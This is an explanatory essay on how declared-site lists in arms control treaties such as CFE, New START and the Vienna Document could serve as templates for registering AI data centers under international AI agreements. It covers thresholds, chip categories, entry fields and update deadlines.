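# Declared-site lists in arms control treaties as templates for AI data centers

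## The five agreements and the idea of listing data centers

Some arms control agreements require a state to hand over a list of the places where it keeps certain weapons or troops, keep the list current, and let other states check it. Five agreements from the end of the Cold War and the decades after it did this, or part of it: the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty), the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), its successor New START, the Vienna Document and the Open Skies Treaty. Most have since lapsed or lost important members. A declared site is a place that a state has listed under such an agreement and opened to checking. Researchers looking for ways to verify international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed something similar for data centers, the large buildings full of specialised chips where companies train and run AI models.

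### Agreements that set ceilings

The 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (CFE) in 1990. Its preamble lists eliminating any capability for surprise attack and large-scale offensive action as a priority. The treaty capped five kinds of weapon, called treaty-limited items, between the Atlantic and the Urals. Each alliance could keep 20,000 battle tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 pieces of artillery, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters, and had 40 months after the treaty entered into force to meet these limits. Smaller, nested zones within the area had their own ceilings. In the innermost zone, which ran from Belgium to Poland and Hungary, each alliance's active units could hold no more than 7,500 tanks. Because of these zone limits, each side needed to know where the other's tanks were, as well as how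 many it had. The treaty was legally binding, including its protocols on information exchange and inspection.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed START in 1991. It was a legally binding treaty on strategic nuclear arms, meaning long-range missiles on land and submarines, heavy bombers, and their warheads. It expired on 5 December 2009.

The United States and Russia replaced it with New START, which they signed on 8 April 2010 and which entered into force on 5 February 2011, again as binding law. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), a briefing for the US Congress, lists three limits for each side: 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not, and 1,550 deployed warheads. Both governments met the limits by February 2018, and in 2021 they extended the treaty to February 2026, the longest extension it allowed. Like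 START, it had a database of the numbers, types and locations of everything it limited, but its monitoring rules were simpler and cheaper.

### Agreements that only made forces visible

The Vienna Document, first adopted in 1990 by the states of what is now the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), sets no limits on the size of forces. The states exchange information about their forces, announce larger military activities in advance, and accept inspections and visits, all to lower the risk of a large offensive or of a false alarm about one. These commitments are politically but not legally binding, so parliaments do not ratify them. The OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011*, an article on that year's revision, describes the document's broad membership as an advantage over other conventional arms agreements, since it binds all 56 states then in the organization.

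The Open Skies Treaty, which is legally binding, was signed on 24 March 1992 and entered into force on 1 January 2002. Its 27 original signatories included the United States and Russia. Members may fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's entire territory at short notice. Satellites can provide equal or better images, as the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance* (2021) notes, but not every member has such satellites, and the shared flights also build familiarity between armed forces. Members flew more than 1,500 missions between 2002 and 2019.

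The significance of an error in the list depends on whether the agreement sets limits. Under the CFE Treaty or New START, if a base has more tanks or missiles than its entry shows, the state may be over a ceiling. Under the Vienna Document, the same surplus is only a false report, because the document doesn't limit the number of tanks. States give up less when they agree to transparency without limits, which is probably one reason so many could agree to the Vienna Document.

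### Declare, update, check, discuss

The agreements share a sequence, although some lack certain steps. States declare their sites and holdings in a data exchange, the scheduled handover of a full list. Between exchanges, they send notifications, which report a change or a planned event by a set deadline. Other states check the list through inspections, overflights or national technical means (their own satellites and other remote sensors). The parties discuss any discrepancies in a standing body.

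| Agreement | Ceilings | Force | Declare | Update | Check | Discuss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFE Treaty | Yes | Legal | Yearly exchange on forces and sites | Notifications | Inspections, national technical means | Joint Consultative Group |
| START | Yes | Legal | Database of arms and locations | Notifications | Inspections, national technical means | Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission |
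| New START | Yes | Legal | Database of arms and locations | Notifications | Inspections, national technical means | Bilateral Consultative Commission |
| Vienna Document | No | Political | Yearly exchange on forces and their peacetime locations | Notice of larger military activities | Inspections, evaluation visits | Forum for Security Co-operation |
| Open Skies Treaty | No | Legal | No list of military sites | None for sites | Overflights | Open Skies Consultative Commission |

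Unlike the other four agreements, Open Skies provides for observation flights but has no list of sites to check. Observers therefore compare what they see from the air with what a state has declared elsewhere, or with what the previous flight recorded.

### What an AI data center is and how to measure it

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia sells or the TPUs that Google designs for its own use. An AI data center houses large numbers of these chips, with their power supply, cooling and networking. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, treats a group of buildings as one data center if they are near each other, usually within 10 kilometres, and share a hardware owner or facility operator. The buildings do not need to be connected by a network.

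The chips sit in servers, which also contain ordinary processors, storage and internal connections. Switches and management machines link the servers. The industry calls the power drawn by all this equipment IT power and measures it in megawatts. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses bring the whole facility's demand to 20 to 50 percent above IT power, according to Epoch AI's figures. A declaration of "300 megawatts" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies IT power or total facility power.

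Counting chips is the most direct measure of size, but a new chip does far more work than an old one. Analysts therefore convert to H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's performance with that of Nvidia's H100 (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). Capacity can also be measured in operations per second. One H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second in the number format common in AI training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements, one of which would require a licence above 10^18 operations per second, or about 1,000 H100s. It puts 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts.

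That last conversion changes over time. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) uses satellite images, regulatory filings and a model of the cooling equipment to estimate that one Google site in Nebraska has 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity. It projects 395 megawatts and 904,000 H100-equivalents for the third quarter of 2028. If the projection is right, power will grow by two thirds while computing capacity more than quadruples, and a list that recorded only megawatts would miss most of the growth in capacity.

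For the purpose of listing, a large data center resembles a military base. It covers a lot of ground, it cannot move, and its heavy electricity use is evident from permits, substations and cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* projects that the Stargate campus OpenAI will use in Abilene, Texas, will need more land than 450 soccer fields and enough electricity for the population of Seattle. A fairly short list could also cover a sizable share of the world's capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 13 large American sites held about 15 percent of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by late 2025.

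The likeness is weaker for small sites, since 100 H100-equivalents fit into a 12-metre container. It also weakens over time, because the largest data centers are growing at a rate few barracks ever matched. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record IT power for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

To see how treaty rules would apply to AI data centers, suppose a state declares 200 of them. One is a campus of three buildings with 300 megawatts of IT power, where several companies rent space for their chips. The campus would hold about 250,000 H100-equivalents at Omaha's present ratio of computing capacity to power, and nearly 690,000 at the ratio projected for 2028. The other 199 sites include a few of similar size and many far smaller ones. The figure of 200 is invented but plausible for a leading AI power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of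 335 to 1,325 data centers of every kind above 10 megawatts worldwide, and note that it is probably an undercount.

### From nuclear inspections to chips

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) was the first close study of the idea of borrowing from arms control. It compared three families of agreements: the non-proliferation treaties, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not build them; the US–Soviet and US–Russian arms limits, including START and New START; and the bans on nuclear tests. In each family, the strongest verification system had no known major failure, though weaker predecessors did fail. IAEA inspections designed around declared facilities repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon, partly by working in buildings next door to the places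 inspectors visited.

Baker describes precedents for declaring the locations of AI chips, which governments may consider sensitive. Nearly all states have disclosed their nuclear energy facilities to the IAEA, and Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Declarations are also easier to check when they give figures for each site. To prove a national total of Russian missiles false, the United States would have to know about many bases, but if Russia reports a number for each base, a visit to a single base can show that its number is false.

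Baker ends the study with "qualified optimism", arguing that with certain preparations, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying rules on AI development that needs very large numbers of chips would be no greater than those nuclear arms control has managed before. Engineers would first have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing the data and software on them. Governments would also have to set up an early, incomplete system whose powers can grow, as happened with nuclear verification. The IAEA began with research reactors, and the superpowers accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

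Baker acknowledges considerable limits. The study examines whether verification could work, but leaves open whether states would want a treaty or whether one would be wise. It covers only AI development that depends on thousands of specialised chips. Nuclear arms control has no counterpart to checking what software does, and chips, unlike uranium enrichment, shed no telltale particles for inspectors to collect. The clean record of the START-type treaties also partly reflects a lack of attempts to cheat, since neither side is known to have kept forces far above the limits. The study also draws its comparison with nuclear treaties, but the CFE Treaty, which covered tens of thousands of conventional military vehicles spread over a continent, seems in some respects closer to the problem of monitoring a country full of data centers than treaties covering a handful of missile bases.

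Later authors have mostly stayed with the nuclear precedent, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes as a widely invoked reference point. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, stress that physical inspections of data centers can often substitute for monitoring technology that does not exist yet. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into checking that declared uses of AI chips comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centers. A site list helps mainly with the second task, because inspectors can use it to see which facilities they still have to account for.

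Proposals differ on how much to list. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that cites the hundreds of inspections under START, would gather AI chips into declared and monitored facilities. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, its monitoring threshold is only 16 H100s. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would inspect only the largest clusters, and perhaps only a random selection of the chips or racks in them. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a registry of chip locations, seven include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections, which are requested visits to places not on the list.

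### What a list of data centers could be for

How complete and up to date the list has to be depends on its purpose. The most modest purpose is reassurance, which is the aim of the Vienna Document and Open Skies. Rival governments would learn roughly how much computing capacity the state has, where it is and who runs it, so they would have less reason to imagine something worse. Forgetting a 2-megawatt site would hardly affect this reassurance, but leaving out the 300-megawatt campus would weaken it a great deal.

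A list meant to give warning has to be updated quickly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rivals that have both paused development of the most advanced AI, and how much time one would have to react if the other secretly resumed. That time shrinks because chips keep accumulating during the pause. In Gan's example, the trailing country needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but 5.74 months two years later, and from month 18.9 the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring moves that date to month 31.8. The payoffs are assumptions and the calibration comes from a scenario, so the trend is more reliable than the exact months. Even so, a list handed over once a year could be older than the whole time available to respond. It would also show new buildings and chips, but not a forbidden training run on chips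 the state had already declared.

The most demanding purpose of a list is to support a cap, either on computing capacity or on what anyone may do with it. Gan describes one such scheme, the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", in which the United States and China declare their computing capacity, inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and training takes place only in audited clusters. Under a cap, even a small omission can matter. An undeclared cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would have only about 4 percent of the example campus's capacity, but it would reach 10^19 operations per second, which one proposal in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison treats as a strict limit. A cap on use is also harder to verify than the CFE Treaty's limits on how many tanks a state held. An inspector could count tanks in a yard, but a row of chips looks the same whether it is being used to answer customers'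 questions or to train a forbidden model.

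## Which places had to be listed: definitions, categories and thresholds

The CFE Treaty has two levels of listing, declared sites and objects of verification. The treaty's *Protocol on Inspection* (1990) defines a declared site as a facility or precisely delineated location that contains at least one object of verification. An object of verification is what inspectors come to count, usually a military unit that holds tanks or other treaty-limited items. If a tank regiment and an artillery regiment share a garrison, the garrison is one declared site with two objects of verification. The difference matters because the number of inspections a state must accept is a percentage of its objects, not its sites.

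### Sites, units and gaps in the CFE Treaty

A declared site includes everything inside its outer boundary. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*, an American commentary, says that interior fences make no difference. The site also includes firing ranges, training areas, workshops, storage areas, helicopter airfields and railway loading points, even outside the fence, if its vehicles, guns or aircraft are permanently or routinely present there. A range used by two garrisons can be part of both sites. According to the commentary, the definition is broad so that inspectors can see the whole facility, except areas that belong only to another unit, and not just the place where the equipment is that day.

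Most objects of verification are army or air force units of a certain size: a brigade, a regiment, an air wing, an independent battalion, or a battalion stationed away from its parent unit. Companies are too small to qualify. If a division has no brigades or regiments and its companies report to it directly, the division itself becomes an object of verification, so that the companies' tanks are still covered. Storage sites, independent repair units, training establishments and airfields also qualify if limited items are permanently or routinely there.

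Two of these facility types have a numerical minimum. An airfield has to be a permanent military complex where at least six combat aircraft or combat helicopters routinely take off and land. A training establishment has to use at least 30 limited items, or more than 12 of any one category. A school with 13 tanks therefore qualifies, and so does one with ten tanks, ten guns and ten armoured vehicles, but a school with eight of each does not. According to the commentary, these minimums are meant to exclude civilian airfields that the military uses only occasionally and schools that keep a few vehicles for teaching. The commentary also notes that the treaty never defines "frequent" or "routinely", although the airfield rule depends on both words. Storage sites have no minimum, so the rule literally covers a site with one stored tank.

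The *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information* (1990) lets a state treat a battalion as part of its parent brigade if the battalion is no more than 15 kilometres from the brigade's headquarters or from a sister battalion. If a brigade has three battalions, each ten kilometres from headquarters, the state can declare either one object of verification or four. Declaring one reduces the number of inspections it has to accept.

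States had no dependable way to check on site what forces outside the army and air force held. Tanks held by naval infantry (marines) counted towards the ceilings, and states had to report where these units were and what they held. But the units were not objects of verification, so other states had no right to a declared-site inspection of them. They could only request a challenge inspection, which the inspected state could refuse.

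The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* exempts some weapons from its ceilings, including those still in manufacture, those used exclusively for research and development, and those awaiting export. Under a mild safeguard against abuse, a state that reports unusually many exempt items in more than two successive yearly exchanges has to explain why if another state asks.

### Missile facilities and military addresses

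START and New START sorted facilities by function. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, an American commentary prepared for the Senate, lists missile, submarine and bomber bases, then facilities for maintenance, loading, production, repair, storage, training, conversion or elimination, testing and space launch. New START's data categories are in much the same order as START's.

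New START's duty to list is stricter for some functions than for others. Any plant that assembles missiles is a production facility, and the state has to declare it. The state can choose whether to list a repair, storage or training facility, but it may not keep limited items at any facility it has not declared. Apart from mobile launchers on field deployment and missiles in transit for up to 30 days, any missile found away from a listed site is a violation, and the other side can prove it without knowing the national total.

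New START also separates deployed from non-deployed items. A missile in its launcher is deployed. When a crew removes it, even for maintenance, both the missile and the empty launcher become non-deployed, and the missile may then be kept only at certain types of listed facility. The ceiling of 800 launchers and bombers includes non-deployed ones so that a state cannot keep a large reserve of empty launchers for breaking out of the treaty. The treaty does not cap the number of spare missiles, but the state has to list them. START used a cruder rule that treated every deployed launcher as if it contained a missile.

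Under the Vienna Document, states exchange yearly lists of military units and their locations. The *Vienna Document 1992* (1992), from the CSCE (later the OSCE), covers each formation and combat unit down to brigade or regiment. States give the normal peacetime location of each unit's headquarters and, for air units, the airfield. The 2011 revision standardised how accurate the coordinates had to be, according to the OSCE. The 1992 exchange has no site boundaries and no separate entries for depots or repair shops. Such a list is quick to compile and shows how an army is organised, but it is little help in finding equipment that belongs to no unit.

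A Vienna-style list for AI would name companies and give the address of each one's chips. That might be enough for reassurance, but a list that has to support a cap needs entries for places, including places where chips are idle.

### Categories for chips and buildings

New START's distinction between deployed and non-deployed missiles carries over quite well to installed and uninstalled chips. An installed chip sits in a server with power, cooling and a network connection. A chip in a warehouse, on a truck or on a repair bench is uninstalled. A finished hall with power and cooling but no chips resembles an empty silo. The list should include both warehouses full of chips and empty halls, even though neither computes anything, because a state that has both can install the chips faster than it could make them or build the hall.

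| Category | What the state would list | Treaty model | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating | Sites with installed AI chips | CFE units, missile bases | Many ordinary data centers look the same |
| Under construction | Halls with a power connection and few or no chips | Empty launchers | Choosing the date when the duty to list begins |
| Chip storage | Warehouses with uninstalled chips | CFE storage sites | Almost no power use and nothing to see from outside |
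| Repair | Workshops that hold chips from other sites | CFE repair units, New START repair facilities | Constant small movements |
| Retirement | Places where chips await destruction or export | CFE decommissioning and reduction sites | Old chips still work |

New START begins to apply to a newly built item at a specific physical event. A missile becomes subject to the treaty when it first leaves the factory, a bomber when its airframe first leaves the assembly building, and a silo when builders have installed and closed its door. Comparable events for a data center would be the connection of its substation or the delivery of its first chips. The substation is the better choice because it is visible and usually comes earlier. Chips arrive late in the project, in ordinary trucks, so a rule based on their delivery would give little warning and be hard for outsiders to check.

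Chips in storage are the hardest to find. Ten thousand H100s, at the usual eight per server, make 1,250 servers, which fit in an ordinary warehouse and draw no power while stored. The CFE practice of listing every storage site regardless of size suits this case in principle, but applied literally it would cover every shop that stocks a graphics card. A minimum well below the one for operating sites would be more realistic. Chips on their way to a repair shop could follow New START's rule for bombers. A bomber visiting another airfield is still listed as based at its home airfield, and is also listed as located at the one it is visiting, so that nobody loses track of it or counts it twice towards a ceiling.

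The CFE rule on retired weapons is a good one to copy. After decommissioning a tank, a state still had to destroy or convert it under the agreed procedures, or remove it from the treaty's area, according to the commentary on *Article IX*. An old chip is slower than a new one but still usable, and a few thousand of them make a cluster. Each chip should stay on the list until it is destroyed or added to the list of the country that imports it. CFE states also had to keep reporting a declared site for three years after the last weapons left, if their armed forces still used it. Emptied data centers should stay listed for a time too, since a hall that keeps its power connection is just as easy to refill.

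Other CFE rules would do harm in a compute agreement. One exempts equipment used exclusively for research and development. Training a new AI model is research and development, so the same exemption could cover the clusters the agreement is about. New START handled a comparable problem more carefully. Its flight test centers for bombers are not open to inspection, so it limits each side to ten test bombers. A compute agreement could likewise exempt some research clusters from inspection and cap their combined size. The naval infantry gap would return if companies had to accept inspections but ministries did not, since a state could then close a cluster to inspectors by transferring it from a cloud company to its defence ministry, without moving any chips. Categories should therefore depend on what is in the building, regardless of who runs it.

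### Power, chip count or performance

A threshold for operating sites can use IT power, the number of chips or their total computing performance. Four examples show how these measures differ: Google's 237-megawatt Omaha site; a hypothetical 2-megawatt AI site, which would have about 1,700 H100-equivalents if it had as many per megawatt as Omaha; a shipping container with 100 H100s; and a 30-megawatt data center that hosts websites and has no AI chips.

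| Threshold | Omaha | 2-megawatt AI site | Container | Ordinary data center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megawatts of IT power | On the list | Off the list | Off the list | On the list |
| 1,000 AI chips | On the list | On the list with H100s, off it with chips twice as fast | Off the list | Off the list |
| 10^18 operations per second (about 1,000 H100s) | On the list | On the list | Off the list | Off the list |
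| 16 H100s | On the list | On the list | On the list | Off the list |

IT power is the easiest of the three to estimate from outside, but a power threshold allows more computing capacity every year. Ten megawatts supports about 8,400 H100-equivalents at Omaha's present ratio and would support about 22,900 at the ratio projected for 2028. A state could then legally keep nearly three times as much computing capacity in a single unlisted building. A power threshold also misses stored chips.

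Inspectors can check chip counts against serial numbers and purchase records. But chip counts have the same weakness over time, and manufacturers now put two processors into one package, so it is unclear whether such a package counts as one chip or two.

Performance comes closest to what the parties would want to limit. Before using it, they would have to agree on a number format, because the same chip performs more operations per second at lower precision, and on a table that converts each chip model into a common unit. The table would need frequent additions. The parties to the CFE Treaty had a similar need, and kept lists of existing weapon types that they could update without formally amending the treaty.

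The level of the threshold matters as much as its unit. Sixteen H100s are two ordinary servers, so the strictest proposal would reach universities, hospitals and small firms. The example state's 200 entries could become thousands, and inspectors could visit only a tiny share of them. With a limit of 1,000 H100-equivalents per site, an owner could spread 18,000, nearly twice the strict limit in one proposal, over twenty sites of 900 each and list none of them. The remedy is to add up everything a single owner controls and require entries for all its sites once the total passes the threshold. The CFE rule that attaches loose companies to their division works in a similar way.

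No single measure is enough, but measures can be combined, as in the CFE rule for training establishments, which used one threshold of 30 items in total and another of 12 items of one kind. A treaty could require states to list any site with more than 1,000 H100-equivalents, installed or stored, and any data center above 10 megawatts of IT power, whatever hardware it contains. The performance threshold would cover small, dense AI sites. Other states could check the power threshold from outside, but it would put many ordinary data centers on the list.

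### Look-alikes

The CFE Treaty had a category called look-alikes for equipment that resembled limited items but did not count towards the ceilings. A look-alike is an armoured vehicle with the same chassis and outward appearance as a personnel carrier or infantry fighting vehicle, but without a gun of 20 millimetres or more and built or altered so that it cannot carry an infantry squad. Radio equipment might fill the troop compartment, for instance. States still had to report how many look-alikes they had and where they were. The Vienna Document required photographs of the interior showing the feature that set the vehicle apart.

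Ordinary data centers could be listed in the same way. The state would report a 30-megawatt web-hosting center as a look-alike, exclude it from any total of AI computing capacity, and show the internal features that distinguish it, such as servers without AI chips or cooling too weak for densely packed AI chips. The number of extra entries would probably be manageable, since the worldwide estimate of data centers above 10 megawatts that Koopmanschap and Barten cite already includes ordinary ones.

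The distinguishing feature is easier to change in a building, however. Converting a radio vehicle back into a troop carrier takes a workshop and produces only one more troop carrier. A data center operator can replace ordinary servers with AI servers hall by hall, putting fewer in each rack if the cooling is weak. Many centers will also have both kinds of server in the same room. Under the CFE Treaty, a unit that held only look-alikes was not an object of verification, so it was not open to declared-site inspection in its own right. Copying that rule would leave the data centers that are easiest to convert outside routine inspection. Look-alike data centers should be open to at least occasional visits, even if they don't count toward the cap.

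### The 300-megawatt campus

The example campus has three buildings of 100 megawatts each. Suppose four companies rent space there for their own chips. Company A fills the first building and half of the second, and B has the other half of the second. C has 60 megawatts of the third building, and D has the other 40.

Under the CFE definition, the campus is one declared site because one outer boundary encloses it, even with fences between the buildings. The CFE wording would be less clear if a public road cut the campus in two. New START suggests a practical answer. The treaty sets no outer boundaries for missile bases, but the parties exchanged diagrams of the places open to inspection, and the boundary on each diagram was the boundary of the inspection site. A warehouse across the road where the tenants keep spare chips would belong to the campus as associated territory.

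The number of objects of verification is a separate matter. Buildings make poor objects, since A's cluster occupies one and a half of them. CFE objects were mostly units under one command, and the nearest equivalent is a cluster under one operator. The entry would then be one site with four objects:

| Object | Location | IT power | H100-equivalents at Omaha's present ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Building 1, half of building 2 | 150 MW | 126,000 |
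| B | Half of building 2 | 50 MW | 42,000 |
| C | Part of building 3 | 60 MW | 50,000 |
| D | Part of building 3 | 40 MW | 34,000 |

The same situation arose under the CFE Treaty at garrisons shared by several countries' forces, which the commentary calls "mixed" sites. Units of different states were always separate objects, and each state was responsible for its own equipment. Areas that belonged to no particular unit were common areas, and inspectors could see them on a visit to any of the units. On the campus, these would be the substation, the cooling plant and the shared network rooms. A visit to A's cluster would cover A's halls and the common areas, but not the halls of B, C and D. This protects tenants who are not under inspection, but A could store extra chips in a neighbour's hall during the visit.

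Some operators own the chips and rent them out by the hour, so hundreds of customers may use one cluster in a day. In that case, each object should be defined by its operator, because a list of customers would quickly go out of date. If a fifth tenant arrived with 900 H100-equivalents, too few for its own entry, its chips would still count toward the campus total. CFE states had to report the total holdings of each declared site as well as those of each object, so the site total included holdings too small to be listed separately.

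Copying the 15-kilometre rule would cause more trouble. If company A had a second data center 12 kilometres away, the state could choose to merge the two clusters into one object of verification and would then have to accept fewer inspections. The rule made some sense for battalions that trained and moved with their brigade. Since data centers don't move, there is little reason to give the state this choice, and each cluster outside the fence should be a separate object.

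The rule also fails in the opposite direction. If A uses fast fibre to connect its 150-megawatt cluster on the campus to its own 100-megawatt data center 400 kilometres away, it may be able to train one model on both. Together they would have 250 megawatts and about 210,000 H100-equivalents, more than either of A's entries shows. No distance limit can capture this, because the two places are joined by a cable and a software schedule. They should still be listed as separate sites, since inspectors can only visit one place at a time. The CFE data exchange offers a way to record such links. When a site held equipment that belonged to a unit based elsewhere, the state had to report the equipment and name the unit. Similarly, A could name each data center in the other's entry and give the combined capacity, and any limit on the size of a training cluster would apply to the combined figure. The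 cross-reference should be required whenever the connection exists, however A claims to use it, because inspectors can confirm that a cable exists but cannot easily tell how much training runs over it.

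## What was declared about each site and how often it was updated

After putting a place on the list, a state had to describe what was there. New START asked for the most detail. For a base with missile silos, the entry had these fields:

| Field | What the state gave |
|---|---|
| Location | Name of the base and coordinates of each silo |
| Item types | Each model of missile and its variant |
| Numbers | Missiles in silos, warheads on those missiles, spare missiles, silos with and without a missile |
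| Unique identifiers | A permanent number for each missile |
| Site diagrams | A plan of the whole base and a plan of its maintenance facility |

The *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, part of New START, required states to mark the site boundary on their diagrams and to show, to scale, the road and rail entrances and the structures meant for missiles or bombers. For underground structures, states had to draw the outline and the vehicle entrances.

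Silo coordinates only had to be accurate to the nearest minute. A minute of latitude is about 1.9 kilometres, which is precise enough to find a silo in open country. START used the same precision. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications*, an American commentary on that treaty, describes a procedure for facilities that looked alike and had the same coordinates. The other side could ask for help telling them apart, and the declaring state had to describe the difference or give finer coordinates. Several data centers can easily stand within one minute of each other, so a list of them should give coordinates to the nearest second (about 31 metres) from the start.

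Under START, only missiles for mobile launchers had unique identifiers. New START extended them to every long-range missile and heavy bomber. Each state applied the numbers with its own technology and could not change them later. A missile in a canister had its number on both the first stage and the canister. For a deployed missile, the number also had to appear on or near the launcher, so inspectors could read it without taking anything apart. If a database has only totals, a state can move one spare missile between two bases and show it to inspectors at both. With identifiers, inspectors would notice they had seen the missile before.

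States reported changes in fixed formats, which the US Department of Defense has published. To report a change in data, a state gave the type of item, the place and its coordinates, the identifiers, the change in number, the new total and the date. Messages were numbered in sequence each year, so a gap would show that one was missing. The receiving side could also check for errors by adding the change to its own last figure and comparing the result with the new total.

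### What CFE and Vienna Document entries contained

Under the CFE Treaty's *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information*, a state gave each site's name, its coordinates, its points of entry and exit, the objects of verification there, and the number of weapons of each type, but no identifiers. It had to report decommissioned weapons and those belonging to internal security forces separately. For weapons awaiting export or used only for research, it had to give only a total for each category.

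Every year, CFE states also reported how many treaty-limited items had entered and left service in the previous 12 months, and how many had entered and left the treaty's area. Other states could use these figures to check the totals. If a state had 2,000 tanks one January, then added 150 and withdrew 100, it should report 2,050 the next January, provided none crossed the area's boundary. The same check would work for chips, with imports and domestic production added and exports and destroyed chips subtracted. It might work better for chips, since the exporting country has its own records of what it shipped.

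In the OSCE's *Vienna Document 1999 of the Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1999), the entry for a land combat unit gives the location of its headquarters, its superior formation, its authorised personnel, the number of weapons of each type, and whether the unit is active. States describe the technical characteristics of each weapon model once. If one state has already described a model, others that use it may confirm the data instead. This approach would suit AI chips very well. One shared data sheet per chip model would be enough, because data centers all over the world use the same models.

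### Deadlines

| Agreement | First list after entry into force | Full update | Changes in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| START | Within 30 days | Every six months, within 30 days of the period's end | Within five days |
| New START | Within 45 days | Every six months, within 30 days of the period's end | Within five days, except for warhead numbers |
| CFE Treaty | Within 30 days | By 15 December, valid from 1 January | Within five days if a unit's holdings change by 10 percent or more |
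| Vienna Document 1999 | None, since it is not a treaty | By 15 December, valid from 1 January | 42 days ahead for large temporary increases in troops |

The first New START database was due by 22 March 2011. The six-month periods began on 1 March, so the first full update described the situation at the end of August and was due by the end of September. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) mentions only these full exchanges, but the notifications in between did more to keep the database current. Apart from the five-day rule, a state had to give at least 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left its factory, so that the other side could watch by satellite. It also had to report whenever a bomber visited another location for more than 24 hours.

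Warhead numbers were exempt from the five-day rule. Crews can change the warheads on a missile without moving it, and the treaty allowed these figures to be up to seven months old by the time the next list arrived. A compute agreement would probably need a similar exemption for what the chips are doing, which can change by the hour.

Under the CFE Treaty and the Vienna Document, states handed over a list on 15 December that described their forces as of the coming 1 January. This is harmless for armies that change slowly, and because every list describes the same date, nobody can count a tank twice if it moves between countries. CFE states also had to give 42 days' notice of permanent changes to the structure of their forces. The Vienna Document requires the same notice for temporary increases, such as adding more than 1,000 troops to an active combat unit for more than 21 days. If the troops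 get no advance notice, as in a surprise exercise, the state has to report the increase by the time it takes effect.

### An entry for a data center

Operator A, which fills one and a half buildings of the example campus, could have an entry like this:

| Field | Entry for A | Nearest treaty model |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Coordinates to the second, diagram of the halls, entrances | New START diagrams, CFE points of entry |
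| Owner and operator | The campus company owns the buildings, A operates the chips | Name of the CFE unit |
| IT power | 150 MW | None |
| Installed chips | 40,000 H100s and 43,000 of a newer model twice as fast | Deployed missiles by type |
| Stored chips | 1,200 spare H100s in the warehouse across the road | Non-deployed missiles |
| Installed capacity | 126,000 H100-equivalents | None |
| Chip identifiers | Serial numbers, in a separate file | New START unique identifiers |
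| Construction stage | Complete | START notice of work on a silo |
| Links | Fast fibre to A's 100 MW data center 400 kilometres away | CFE entry for equipment from a unit based elsewhere |

Reported IT power and chip numbers can be partly checked against each other. If A reported 150 megawatts but only 60,000 H100-equivalents, it would have less than half of Omaha's computing capacity per megawatt. There might be an innocent reason, such as old chips or halls that are still half empty, but other states would know to ask about the difference.

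A list of data centers needs separate fields for owner and operator. Unlike an army unit, which has one commander, a data center may have a landlord, a company that runs the chips and a bank that owns them. The operator matters most for the list because it knows what is installed and can answer questions.

The CFE rule on 10 percent changes would work badly if a compute agreement copied it unchanged. Ten percent of a regiment's 40 tanks is four tanks, but 10 percent of A's capacity is 12,600 H100-equivalents. A could add slightly less than that, which is still more than one proposal's strict limit for a single cluster, and report nothing until the next yearly exchange. Yet a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to report a delivery of 13 servers. A fixed number would be better. If states had to report each net change of 5,000 H100-equivalents, and A's capacity grew 2.5-fold a year,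 A would trigger a report about every 16 days at first. The new rule should also measure changes from the last report. The CFE text measures them from the last yearly exchange, which leaves it unclear whether a unit that has already reported a 10 percent rise must report again after adding a few more tanks.

### Serial numbers as unique identifiers

Manufacturers already assign serial numbers to AI chips. This is an advantage over missiles, because the state that declares the chips doesn't control the numbers and the manufacturer has its own record of them. If a chip sold to a company in one country turns up in another, or its serial number appears in two entries at once, at least one record is wrong.

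Scale is the main obstacle. A person could read a database listing every New START missile and bomber, but the example campus alone might have 250,000 chips. If 5 percent of them failed and were replaced each year, the campus would swap about 34 a day. Computers can easily handle a file that size, but sending a separate notification for every swap, as under New START, would make the important ones hard to find. Operators could instead update the file of serial numbers once a month and send notifications only for changes in capacity.

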